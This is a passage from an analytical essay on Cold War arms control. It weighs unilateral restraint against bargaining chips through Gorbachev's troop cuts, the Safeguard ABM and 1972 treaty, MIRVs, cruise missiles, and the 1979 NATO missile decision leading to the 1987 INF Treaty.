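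Gorbachev's next major unilateral step was received much better. On 7 December 1988 he told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without waiting for NATO to do the same. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and remove assault troops and river-crossing equipment. Including cuts in the western Soviet Union, the reductions would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

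Andrew Goodpaster, a retired general who had commanded NATO's forces, called this the most significant step since the alliance was founded. Some officials remained skeptical, including Brent Scowcroft, who was about to become Bush's national security adviser and still suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the West. But it was now much harder to argue that only the language of Soviet policy had changed.

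The troop cuts differed from the 1985 testing pause mainly in what a hostile Soviet government would have had to give up. NATO most feared a sudden armoured attack in Europe. A government planning such an attack would have needed tank divisions and bridging equipment close to the border, while a government concerned only with defence could spare them. The troop cuts were therefore a costly signal in Kydd's sense. The testing pause was not, because a government that had just finished a series of tests could announce a five-month pause whatever its intentions.

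Some invented percentages show how large the difference could be. Suppose a Western official sees a 30% chance that Gorbachev is trustworthy, and thinks that a trustworthy leader would take all of these steps but that 90% of exploiters would also announce a short test halt. The announcement raises the official's trust only to 32%. If half of all exploiters would keep up the halt for nineteen months while the other side went on testing, keeping it up raises trust to 46%. If only a quarter of those exploiters would also give up the tank divisions, giving them up raises trust to 77%.

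Western governments could also see the cuts happening. In January 1989 Gorbachev announced that he would reduce weapons production by nearly 20%. By 1991 the U.S. Department of Defense was reporting that the largest cuts, of almost 30%, were in the production of weapons for regional wars. NATO countries responded mainly by negotiating, and in November 1990 they and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

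The comparison with 1985 is imperfect, because by December 1988 Gorbachev had already made concessions on missiles and begun to withdraw from Afghanistan. Western leaders also knew him by then, which they hadn't in the summer of 1985. The troop cuts, like his other concessions, could have been meant to save money, though that explains less well why he removed tanks and bridging equipment from the front line.

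### When does a rival respond?

Bidgood and Revill draw advice from the cases of 1969, 1985 and 1991. A state that wants reciprocation should act when it and its rival are at similar stages of military modernisation. It should choose steps that require sacrifice, are hard to reverse and build on recent agreements. To gain trust, it should tell the rival privately before it tells the public. If it hopes for a treaty later, it should specify what the step covers and show publicly that it has carried the step out, even if the rival doesn't respond or doesn't believe it.

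Gorbachev's test halt had several weaknesses. The two sides were at different stages of modernisation, he could resume testing whenever he liked, and Reagan had one day's notice. The short notice explains less than it seems to, because Bush's 1991 cuts drew a response after only a few hours' notice, though the accompanying briefing and telephone call may have mattered more than the number of hours. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that they can't tell whether the personal approach, the good relationship between the leaders or the size of the cuts made the difference.

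The US renunciation of biological weapons met more of the conditions. The United States destroyed its stocks, converted its facilities and let a Soviet minister see one, but the Soviet programme still grew. A state can show a rival that it has kept its word, but doing so gives the state no information about the rival's actions.

Governments find it easiest to match restraint when both sides have finished building weapons, as in 1991, but by then restraint prevents less. A joint halt in 1985 would have interfered with weapons the United States was still developing, which made it more valuable as arms control but also gave Washington a stronger reason to refuse. Bidgood and Revill therefore expect little response to nuclear initiatives now, while the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals, and hope for better prospects once spending levels off.

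They also warn that three American and Soviet cases can't support general conclusions, and offer their findings as hypotheses. They discuss several influences on the outcome, including how a state announces its step, the stage of weapons development, domestic politics, timing and the leaders themselves. Three cases are too few to separate these influences. All three were followed by a treaty, or at least by progress towards one, and a sample that included more complete failures might lead to different conclusions.

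More recent cases in the study's annex are mixed. India and Pakistan have each observed a unilateral halt to nuclear testing since 1998 without a treaty, although both have kept modernising their forces. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea and 54 companies supported it, but Russia and China responded negatively. In 2019 Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles until American ones appeared in the same regions. The United States, which had just accused Russia of violating the treaty that banned such missiles, showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022, and Russia dropped the pledge in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, who wrote the annex's account of the pledge, thinks it slowed the missile race in Europe somewhat, though he notes that sceptics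 attribute the delay to a shortage of Russian missiles.

The advice to choose steps that are hard to reverse conflicts with Osgood's rule that early steps should be safe even if the rival exploits them. A test halt fits Osgood's rule because a government can end it, but that also means a suspicious rival learns little from it. Destroying a weapon is more convincing but is a worse mistake if the rival turns out to be hostile.

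A government can safely make an irreversible cut if it has weapons to spare. The Soviet Union could disband six tank divisions for good and still have more tanks than it needed to defend itself. The United States could renounce biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. But a rival may discount the loss of weapons a government doesn't need, as Carter did when Brezhnev gave up a neutron bomb he had no use for. The tank divisions were unusual because the Soviet Union did not need them but NATO still feared them.

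A state without such a surplus could start with a reversible step and maintain it until the sacrifice becomes hard to dismiss, as Gorbachev did with his nuclear test halt. This keeps the early risk low, as Osgood wanted, and lets evidence of the state's sincerity accumulate. But the approach is slow, and Gorbachev's nineteen-month halt could not win over the Reagan administration, which wanted to keep testing whatever it thought of him.

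## How a bargaining chip works, and the missile defence trade of 1972

Gorbachev's test halt gave the Reagan administration nineteen months without Soviet nuclear tests and required no concession in return. Supporters of bargaining chips would say this was predictable, because a rival makes concessions only for what it cannot get without them, and a state that stops first has nothing left to trade. In their view, a state should keep building until the rival wants the programme stopped badly enough to stop something of its own.

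Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, made this argument in January 1970, two months after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, wanted to delay expanding Safeguard, a system of interceptor missiles meant to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. Kissinger told Nixon in *FY 71 Safeguard ABM Deployment Decision* (1970) that Safeguard was "the U.S. weapons system the Soviets seem most anxious to stop". He thought the Soviets would have much less incentive to negotiate seriously if the United States delayed the expansion.

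### What leverage is worth

Suppose an agreement would give two states 10 units of benefit to divide, in money saved and danger avoided. Each side's no-deal outcome is what it gets if the talks fail. The surplus is what remains of the 10 after subtracting both no-deal outcomes. In a simple model of bargaining, each side receives its no-deal outcome plus half the surplus. If each would get 2 without a deal, the surplus is 6 and each gets 5 with one.

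One side now spends 1 unit on a weapon that raises its own no-deal outcome to 3 and cuts the rival's to 0. The surplus is 7, which the two sides split equally. The builder gets 3 + 3.5 = 6.5, or 5.5 after paying for the weapon, and the rival gets 3.5. The table adds two ways the plan can go wrong.

| What happens | No-deal outcomes (builder, rival) | Builder's net result | Rival's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
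| Neither side builds | 2, 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Builder trades the weapon away | 3, 0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Rival spends 1 to match it before the deal | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Builder can no longer give it up, so there is no deal | 3, 0 | 2 | 0 |

A state that stops first moves the no-deal outcomes the other way. If its restraint leaves it with 1 and the rival with 3, it can expect only 4 from a deal. (The model assumes a rival that takes all it can get. It has no place for the kind Osgood hoped for, which would stop once it felt safe.)

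The weapon adds 1.5 to the builder's share, half the sum of the builder's gain (1) and the rival's loss (2). Most of the benefit therefore comes from the rival's fear. If the weapon did not worry the rival, the rival's no-deal outcome would stay at 2, and the builder would get 5.5, or 4.5 net, which is less than it would have had without the weapon.

Timing matters because a rival does better by matching the weapon (4) than by giving in (3.5). If it matches, both sides end up with 4 when they could have had 5. With these numbers, deciding whether to build a chip is a prisoner's dilemma. Hayes reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. He argues that in talks aimed at equal forces, a state that trades a real programme for a chip ends up behind, so each side brings chips of its own.

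The risks also have to be low. The builder gains half a unit if everything works, loses 1 if the rival matches the weapon, and loses 3 if it can't give the weapon up. If matching is the only danger, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of it is below one in three. If the only danger is that the builder can't give the weapon up, the chance has to be below one in seven. A more frightening or cheaper weapon would make the gamble worth taking at higher risks.

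These figures are invented, and Iklé and Leites (1961) warned in *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities* that formal models of bargaining may give at best broad generalisations about political negotiations. The broad generalisation here has some support. The political scientist Hopmann studied the European security conference of the 1970s and found that a state's influence over the final text was related to what it would have lost if the talks had failed, and to its resources, especially military ones.

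A bargaining chip therefore works when the rival fears the system, the builder is willing to give it up, and the trade comes before the rival has matched it. The same conditions apply when the chip is a restriction, such as export controls, instead of a weapon.

### Why a frightening weapon is hard to give up

The first two conditions conflict. The other side won't make concessions for a weapon that its owner seems ready to drop, so the government has to develop and test it energetically and argue in public that the country needs it. According to Hayes, officers and contractors then tie their careers to the programme, the money already spent becomes a reason to finish, and some people inside and outside government come to believe the public argument.

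In the model, this means that the builder's no-deal outcome keeps rising. If the builder comes to value having the weapon at 11, more than the ten units on offer, there is no surplus left to divide and the two sides are in deadlock. For example, the Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* (1985) held that no conceivable Soviet cut in missiles could justify giving up Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

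A government that announces it is willing to trade a weapon away has the opposite problem, because its rival can wait for it to lose interest in the weapon. Kissinger warned Nixon that Safeguard's bargaining value could disappear if the administration appeared "either too intransigent or too flexible" when it defended the budget at home. Soviet leaders could follow the debate in Congress, so the administration had to convince senators that it would trade the system while also convincing the Soviets that it would build the system if there was no deal.

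The best chip is a weapon that frightens the rival more than it helps its owner. Safeguard came close to this. One US Army analysis found that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out Soviet attack. American planners feared that as few as three to five sophisticated missiles, properly aimed, might get through the parts of the system that protected wider areas. But Kissinger expected Soviet planners to be far more cautious about relying on such tactics, and to assume they needed about 100 missiles. The Soviet Union might therefore make concessions to stop a system that the Americans themselves seriously doubted.

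### The Senate fight over Safeguard

In 1966 the Soviet Union began building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, before the United States had started building one. President Johnson proposed talks to limit both missile defences and offensive missiles. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that Johnson raised the subject repeatedly when he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, and that Kosygin stonewalled or talked about something else. Johnson then approved a limited American ABM system called Sentinel.

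Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969. He planned twelve sites, starting with two that would protect Minuteman missiles in North Dakota and Montana. In *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*, the US Army historian Lang (2017) writes that Safeguard was also meant to defend against a future Chinese missile force and accidental launches.

Opposition to the ABM system was unusually strong for a major weapon. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved deployment by only 10 votes to 7. In a dispatch published by University of Toronto Libraries as *30 June 1969*, the Canadian ambassador reported that opponents would file a minority report, the first against a major defence system that most commentators could remember. Some opponents wanted to continue the research without deploying the system. Senator Edmund Muskie said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record that an effective ABM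 system might be possible one day, but that the country would regret deploying one too early.

On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith that would have stopped both research on Safeguard and its deployment, while allowing work on other ABM systems (Voteview, *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54*). A tied amendment fails, so it had already lost when Vice President Spiro Agnew added his vote, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* notes, though historians often credit him with breaking the tie. A second amendment, which would have allowed research but barred deployment, failed by 49 votes to 51, according to Voteview. If one senator had switched sides on the first vote, Nixon would have gone into the talks without Safeguard.

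By January 1970 the Pentagon wanted money for more sites. The Army's estimate for the full system had risen from $10 billion to $11.7 billion in about eight months, and Kissinger expected "another bloody fight on the Hill".

The State Department thought the expansion would help less than Kissinger claimed. In *NSC Discussion of SAFEGUARD*, a briefing for the Secretary of State, Spiers (1970) judged that expanding the system would strengthen the American position somewhat, and that a delay would not seriously weaken it as long as work on the first sites continued. He was more worried that the administration would ask Congress for the expansion and lose. If the Soviets concluded that Safeguard would probably never be built, he wrote, their incentive to accept limits on both sides might shrink "almost to the vanishing point". In the model, a public defeat would return the Soviet no-deal outcome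 to 2. Spiers wanted the administration to tell Congress explicitly that it would scale the system back if Moscow agreed to suitable limits.

The administration got its money. On 12 August 1970 senators voted 52 to 47 against removing $322.2 million for additional sites, according to Voteview.

### What the two sides traded

By then Moscow had already accepted a tight limit on missile defences. In April 1970 the American delegation offered, as one option, to let each side defend only its capital. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have strengthened their case to Congress for more sites. But the Soviet delegation showed interest within weeks. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and one of Kissinger's aides worried that the news would leak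 and hurt Safeguard's chances in the Senate. The Soviets reaffirmed their choice in August, the month of the second Senate fight.

Safeguard's remaining use was to obtain limits on Soviet offensive missiles, which Nixon and Kissinger had wanted from the start. Moscow increasingly pressed for a separate agreement on defences, while Washington wanted to link defences to offensive weapons. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would work out an ABM agreement together with some measures on offensive weapons.

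Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles. It also banned sea-based, air-based and space-based systems and restricted radars. Neither country wanted its second site, so a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one each. The Soviets kept their Moscow site and the Americans kept their North Dakota site, which Congress soon phased out.

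The second agreement froze launchers for five years. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 intercontinental missiles, against 1,054 American ones. It could also build up to 950 modern submarine missiles if it retired older ones, while the United States had 656. Marshall Wright, a congressional aide in the administration, expected trouble explaining that the Soviets got higher limits because only they had been building. He predicted that most Americans would reply, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one". That reply is also the best argument for bargaining chips in the episode, because the United States traded a defensive programme for a defensive limit but had no new missiles or submarines under construction to trade for lower Soviet ceilings.

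*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared to help defend the agreements, advised comparing the result with what would happen without an agreement, not with an ideal one. The United States could not compete in missile numbers until 1978. At the rate they were building, the Soviets could have had 80 to 85 modern missile submarines in five years, whereas the agreement held them to 62. The notes conceded that Moscow might not have planned to build more land-based missiles anyway. Hayes thought the Soviets wanted to move on to testing a new generation of missiles, in which case they gave up little by accepting the freeze.

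The United States also gave up little by trading Safeguard away. According to the same notes, the administration "could not get full Safeguard through Congress under any circumstances", and even a four-site version tended to win support only as a bargaining chip. Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the sites proposed to protect missiles.

Hayes finds a similar pattern in the Washington Naval Conference of 1922. The United States abandoned a huge wartime shipbuilding programme that Congress was unlikely to keep funding. Britain scrapped many ships that were already obsolete, and Japan accepted a ceiling well above the fleet it had. In both cases the Americans could easily give up a weapons programme because enthusiasm for it at home had run out, but that also risked making it worthless as a bargaining chip.

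### Did Moscow limit its defences because of Safeguard?

Defenders of bargaining chips claim that Moscow would not have limited its missile defences if Congress had refused to fund an American ABM system. The order of events gives them some support. When Johnson asked for talks in 1967, only the Soviet Union was building an ABM system, and Kosygin stonewalled. In June 1968, after the American Sentinel system had been approved, Kosygin wrote that he was ready to exchange views "more concretely". At the first round of SALT in 1969, the Soviet delegates expressed concern about Safeguard, and their chief negotiator called ABM systems destabilising.

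But the Soviets had other reasons to wait until 1968 and to accept limits afterwards. Kieninger argues that they wanted to negotiate only once they had caught up in offensive missiles, which they were building quickly. They were also losing confidence in their own defences. A CIA paper of August 1970 noted that they had scaled back the system around Moscow, probably because they had realised that a determined attacker could overwhelm it or exhaust its interceptors. Burr writes that Kissinger did not know about this change when he analysed the Soviet position in January 1970. American planners had justified multiple warheads partly as a way to defeat Soviet defences, so the warheads may have done as much as Safeguard to make those defences seem not worth the money.

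Soviet leaders accepted the capital-only limit after Congress had funded two Safeguard sites but before the Senate fight over more, so the second round of funding wasn't needed to get a limit on defences. It may, however, have helped Washington insist on the missile freeze. There is a stronger case that the original two sites mattered. If the Senate had killed Safeguard in 1969, Soviet leaders could have kept their system and faced no American one. They might still have signed a treaty that let them keep the Moscow site and stopped the United States from trying again later, but they would have had less reason to accept limits on missiles in return. Safeguard probably improved the terms, but it goes too far to say that the Soviet Union limited its defences only because Congress funded the American system.

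### The warheads Washington kept

The 1972 agreements did not restrict separately aimed warheads, or MIRVs. Johnson had approved the American programme in January 1965, and the first flight test took place on 16 August 1968.

A ban on MIRVs would have been easiest to verify before testing was complete. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but they could not show how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo. By June 1969 the United States had carried out seven MIRV tests with Minuteman missiles and had scheduled 21 more over the following year. In April Senator Edward Brooke had urged Nixon to propose an immediate halt to testing. Kissinger advised against it because it would limit the president's options.

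Gerard Smith went further and proposed that both sides "stop where we are", with no MIRVs, no ABM systems and no additional missile launchers. He told the National Security Council that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency warned that the American lead would not last. It predicted that by 1978 the Soviets could put eight warheads on each of their large SS-9 missiles, so 400 missiles could carry 3,200 warheads. If an attacker needed two warheads to be sure of destroying each silo, 250 SS-9s could threaten all of the roughly 1,000 Minuteman silos. With one warhead per missile, the same attack would take 2,000 missiles. Multiple warheads therefore made it more tempting to strike first in a crisis.

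Nixon would not let him present the plan to the Soviets, and called MIRVs the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line". In April 1970 the White House proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with inspections on Soviet territory. Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger added the inspections so that Moscow would refuse and Congress would be satisfied. The proposal would also have left only the United States with a tested design. Moscow countered with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and had no inspections. This would have let the Soviets catch up, and Washington could not have checked whether they were producing MIRVs. In 1972 Kissinger's office blamed the Soviets for the failure.

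The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970 and planned to use them to raise the number of warheads on its Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, put the count under the agreement at about 5,900 American warheads on land-based and submarine missiles against 3,700 Soviet ones. The Soviets began deploying their own MIRVs in 1974 and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force. By 1985, the Heritage Foundation counted 9,500 Soviet strategic warheads of all kinds.

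In the model, this is the case where the rival matches the weapon and each side nets 4. The actual outcome may have been worse, since each side's land-based missiles were now more vulnerable to the other's. Hayes, writing in 1974, treated MIRVs as a bargaining chip that Washington missed the chance to trade because the programme had gained too much momentum. Documents declassified since then suggest that Nixon never intended to trade them.

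His defenders can reply that a ban might have been unattainable. The Soviet delegation did not raise MIRVs in the first round of talks, and nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's plan. The Soviets were also building launchers faster, so the United States could stay ahead for a few years only in warheads. But this is a reason to keep a useful weapon, and it does not support building one in order to trade it.

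### The cruise missile

The cruise missile fits the theory of bargaining chips better, because the US military did not particularly want it at first. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead at low altitude. The 1972 agreements limited ballistic missiles but did not mention cruise missiles. That summer Laird asked Congress for money to develop a long-range version for submarines, and in 1973 Kissinger supported the programme as something to trade in the next round of talks.

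Cruise missile technology then improved, and the Pentagon found more uses for it. President Carter chose cruise missiles over the B-1 bomber in 1977, so trading them away after that would also have meant giving up the B-1's replacement. In 1979 NATO decided to base a ground-launched version in Europe. By 1982 the United States was planning to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory*. The first bomber-launched missiles entered service that year, and the Soviet Union deployed its own equivalent about two years later.

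The Heritage Foundation blames arms control itself for this, arguing that limits on ballistic missile launchers pushed both countries into developing cruise missiles. That is a version of Smith's warning about permitted channels, but Heritage drew the opposite lesson and opposed further limits on research.

### When talks become a reason to build

By 1977 the practice was familiar enough that Robert Bresler and Robert Gray wrote an article about it, "The Bargaining Chip and SALT", in *Political Science Quarterly*. The Christian Science Monitor article, by someone who had been involved in the talks, says that supporters had at some point called nearly every strategic weapon of the SALT decade a bargaining chip. In the author's view, the United States had traded only the ABM system and deployed all the others in quantity, and it was no coincidence that the ABM system had faced extraordinary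 opposition at home.

The author was writing about the MX missile, which the Reagan administration was defending as a bargaining chip. Carter's negotiators could have agreed to ban new land-based missiles with MIRVs but had declined, and the author doubted that Reagan's would be more willing. Gerard Smith and Paul Warnke, both former chief negotiators, objected to defending any weapon as a bargaining chip, arguing that a weapon the country needs can be justified on its merits.

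Their objection is somewhat too simple, because a weapon can be worth building for its effect on the rival even if its direct military value is modest. The record is also less uniform than the article suggests. In 1972 Kissinger's office listed the B-1 among the programmes that would keep Moscow interested in negotiating, but Carter later cancelled it without getting anything in return. The MX, renamed the Peacekeeper, did serve as a bargaining chip in President Bush's conditional offer of January 1992, but by then it had been deployed for several years.

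Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, wrote in the winter of 1985 that it often seemed to be "the arms negotiations that are driving the arms race". Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013), a retrospective on Schelling's article of the same name, explains that he admired the ABM Treaty but considered it the "end point of successful arms control". He complained that negotiators afterwards concentrated on the number of weapons and lost sight of what kind they were. A government that expects to bargain over numbers has a reason to have more weapons when talks begin. Safeguard is a smaller example of this effect, since Congress might not have paid for the additional sites without talks in which to use them.

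Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, thinks that Schelling misread what Washington wanted. American leaders used arms control to reduce the risk of war and preserve the superpowers' dominance, but they also had to convince allies that the United States could still defend them. Improving American weapons helped convince those allies and reassured sceptics in Congress, much as the promise of more underground tests had in 1963. Cameron adds that reassured allies had less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. If he is right, Washington could not easily have traded away MIRVs in the early 1970s, because it needed such improvements to make the agreements acceptable at home and abroad.

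## The European missiles and the treaty of 1987

The need to reassure allies made MIRVs hard to trade away, but it also led to the strongest case for building weapons first. In December 1979 NATO decided to base new American missiles in Western Europe, largely to calm West Germany, and at the same meeting offered to negotiate over them. Eight years later Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

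### The decision of 1979

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was replacing its old European missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile and more accurate and carried three warheads. It could hit any country in Western Europe but could not reach most of the United States. By Western counts, the Soviet Union had more than 100 SS-20 launchers when NATO met in 1979 and more than 400 by the mid-1980s.

Soviet officials seem to have expected little reaction to the missile. Vitaly Kataev, who worked on the arms industry for the Central Committee, later said that the defence minister and a few party secretaries chose it without expert advice (Savranskaya and Blanton, *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*). *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) cites evidence that defence officials saw the missile as a modernisation. One Soviet general later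 admitted that "we did not anticipate some of the consequences".

West German officials feared that in a war NATO would run out of long-range weapons based in Europe before the Soviet Union did. An American president would then have to rely on missiles based in the United States, and might decide not to use them because that would invite an attack on American cities. American officials were less worried. One told the West Germans in 1978 that the strategic situation had "not fundamentally changed", although perceptions of it had. British diplomats thought the West Germans had overreacted, but agreed that NATO had to avoid a loss of confidence.

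On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers approved 108 launchers for the Pershing II, a ballistic missile, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. Each of the 572 missiles would carry one warhead. In their communiqué, NATO (1979), the ministers also promised to withdraw 1,000 other American warheads from Europe and backed an American offer of talks as soon as possible. They called the commitment to deploy the foundation for serious negotiations, and said NATO would review its requirements "in the light of concrete results".

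The allies wanted to pair deployment with talks for different reasons. British diplomats worried that NATO would be in a weak position in any early talks, and that hesitant governments would use talks as "an excuse not to go ahead" with the missiles. West Germany needed talks as political cover for accepting the missiles, and insisted that other allies take some too. American officials expected that deploying the missiles without offering talks would damage relations with Moscow.

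Pairing the deployment with an offer to negotiate made the missiles easier to trade. NATO had said in advance that negotiations could change its plans, so a government that gave up the missiles in a deal would still be carrying out the 1979 decision. Some host governments wanted a way out of an unpopular deployment, which made the offer believable. The first missiles would not arrive until late 1983, so Moscow had four years to make a deal before it faced them.

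NATO was less accommodating in private. *The zero option and NATO’s dual-track decision* quotes an internal report which held that the need for new missiles "stands on its own, independent from arms control". The article calls it a paradox that governments considered the missiles necessary but lacked the political will to rule out trading all of them away. This was useful for bargaining because Soviet leaders had reason to think both that NATO would deploy the missiles and that it might give them up.

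### The zero option and the walkout

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Under this "zero option", Moscow would have destroyed hundreds of missiles in return for a promise not to deploy American ones. Andrei Grachev, later Gorbachev's spokesman, believed that the Americans who drafted it had expected Moscow to refuse and wanted a strong negotiating position and a propaganda success.

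Public protest helped make the zero option attractive. Large crowds in Western Europe were demonstrating against the missiles, and host governments could defend an offer to deploy none more easily than an offer to deploy fewer. The 1979 decision had left room for such an offer. NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979) describes arms control as an effort "to obviate the need for such deployments".

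The protests also gave Moscow a reason to wait. Arva Floyd, a State Department analyst, had predicted in August 1979 that Soviet leaders would make simple proposals to rally West European opposition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Brezhnev did not believe that NATO would deploy its missiles. If he expected Western voters to stop them, he had little reason to make concessions for their removal. In November 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployment, the first missiles arrived, and Soviet negotiators walked out.

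### What Gorbachev conceded

A year later the two governments agreed to resume talks, now covering strategic and space weapons as well. Soviet negotiators returned with much the same positions as in 1983. Those positions began to change after Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in stages, beginning with medium-range missiles in Europe and half of all strategic weapons. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had supervised the draft. Soviet military studies had found by the early 1970s that troops could not advance across a nuclear battlefield in Europe. Removing nuclear weapons from the continent would therefore have suited the Soviet army, which had an advantage in conventional forces.

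When Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October, he agreed to leave British and French weapons out of the count and to make deep cuts in Soviet missiles in Asia. Savranskaya and Blanton think this amounted to accepting the zero option. But he offered these concessions only as part of a package that also limited American missile defence. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and in March the Soviet side proposed inspections more intrusive than Washington was willing to accept.

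Gorbachev made his most disputed concession in April, when he agreed that the treaty would cover the SS-23, or Oka, a new Soviet missile that Moscow said could fly only 400 kilometres. Secretary of State George Shultz had said that the United States would deploy similar missiles if the treaty left it out. Gorbachev agreed before Akhromeyev joined the meeting, and the Soviet Union later destroyed 239 Okas. Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". But the concession was less one-sided than it looked, because a Soviet paper from October 1987 put the range of a modified Oka at up to 600 kilometres and advised against telling the Americans.

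The leaders signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) gives the numbers of missiles destroyed:

| Type of missile | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The 677 American missiles exceeded the 572 that NATO had planned because they included some that the United States had never deployed. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s. Each could carry three warheads, so together they could carry nearly three times as many as the 677 American missiles.

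### Did strength or reassurance bring the treaty?

Soviet records support the claim that the American deployment made it worthwhile for Moscow to trade away its missiles. ENRS's *NATO's Double-Track Decision* makes a broader claim, that Soviet leaders could neither give up their missiles nor compete with NATO technologically, so the 1979 decision began the end of the Soviet Union as a superpower. That can't be quite right, since they did give up their missiles under the 1987 treaty.

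Gorbachev called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple" because they could strike Soviet targets with very little warning. On 8 October 1986, days before the Reykjavik summit, he told the Politburo that Moscow had to make concessions on medium-range missiles and that the arms race was overloading the economy. Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister when Moscow deployed the SS-20, called the deployment "a major error in our European policy". National Review reproduces the exchange from the German magazine Der Spiegel. Soviet officers supported the treaty because it removed the American missiles they feared most, although many opposed including shorter-range missiles.

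Deployment alone did not produce a deal. The American missiles had been arriving for more than a year when Gorbachev took power, and Moscow had offered little in exchange for their removal. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired", because Soviet leaders responded by preparing for a long confrontation.

The decision to separate the missiles from the rest of the package is the best-documented step. On 25 February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum supporting it. Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan and that right-wing officials dominated his administration, so only a major new initiative could produce any treaty before Reagan left office. He added that it would make up for the damage to the Soviet image in Europe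 when Moscow ended its nuclear test moratorium the next day. He said little about the military balance. According to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), Gromyko called the move "a step backwards" at the Politburo meeting on 26 February, even though he suggested it himself.

Gorbachev gave up a demand for nothing in return, to show that he was serious and to make an agreement easier for the other side. Osgood would have recognised this reasoning. So the best example of a bargaining chip also includes a unilateral concession by the state that was supposed to be responding to pressure.

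Historians disagree about how much Reagan's behaviour helped. Admirers of his strategy cite two directives from 1982 and early 1983 that called for building strength and containing Soviet expansion. The historian Leffler argues in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) that Gorbachev was reassured by Reagan's goodwill, his wish to negotiate and the interest both men had in abolishing nuclear weapons. American documents support part of this. When Gorbachev proposed abolition in 1986, some officials wanted to dismiss it as a publicity stunt, but Reagan refused.

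NATO's missiles began arriving in late 1983, but there was no treaty before Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Nobody can know what he would have done if the missiles had never arrived, though his test moratorium and his troop cuts of 1988 suggest that he might have reduced the SS-20 force anyway. It is much less likely that he would have destroyed every SS-20, including those in Asia, if NATO had had no comparable missiles to give up in return. The deployment gave Washington something to trade, but it probably took a leader with Gorbachev's aims to accept the trade.

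### The chip Reagan would not trade

In March 1983, Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Several of his advisers, including Shultz, hoped to trade limits on it for large cuts in Soviet missiles.

The best opportunity came at Reykjavik, where Gorbachev offered deep cuts in strategic weapons if the United States confined SDI research to laboratories for ten years. According to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan's last offer was that both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years while continuing the "research, development, and testing" it permitted. The talks collapsed over this difference because Reagan valued an unrestricted SDI more than anything Gorbachev offered for it.

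Some supporters think SDI still succeeded by showing Soviet leaders that they could not win a race in advanced technology. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, always felt that it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Gorbachev's remarks to the Politburo before Reykjavik provide some support for this view. He said "we will be finished" if the Americans forced a second arms race on the Soviet Union.

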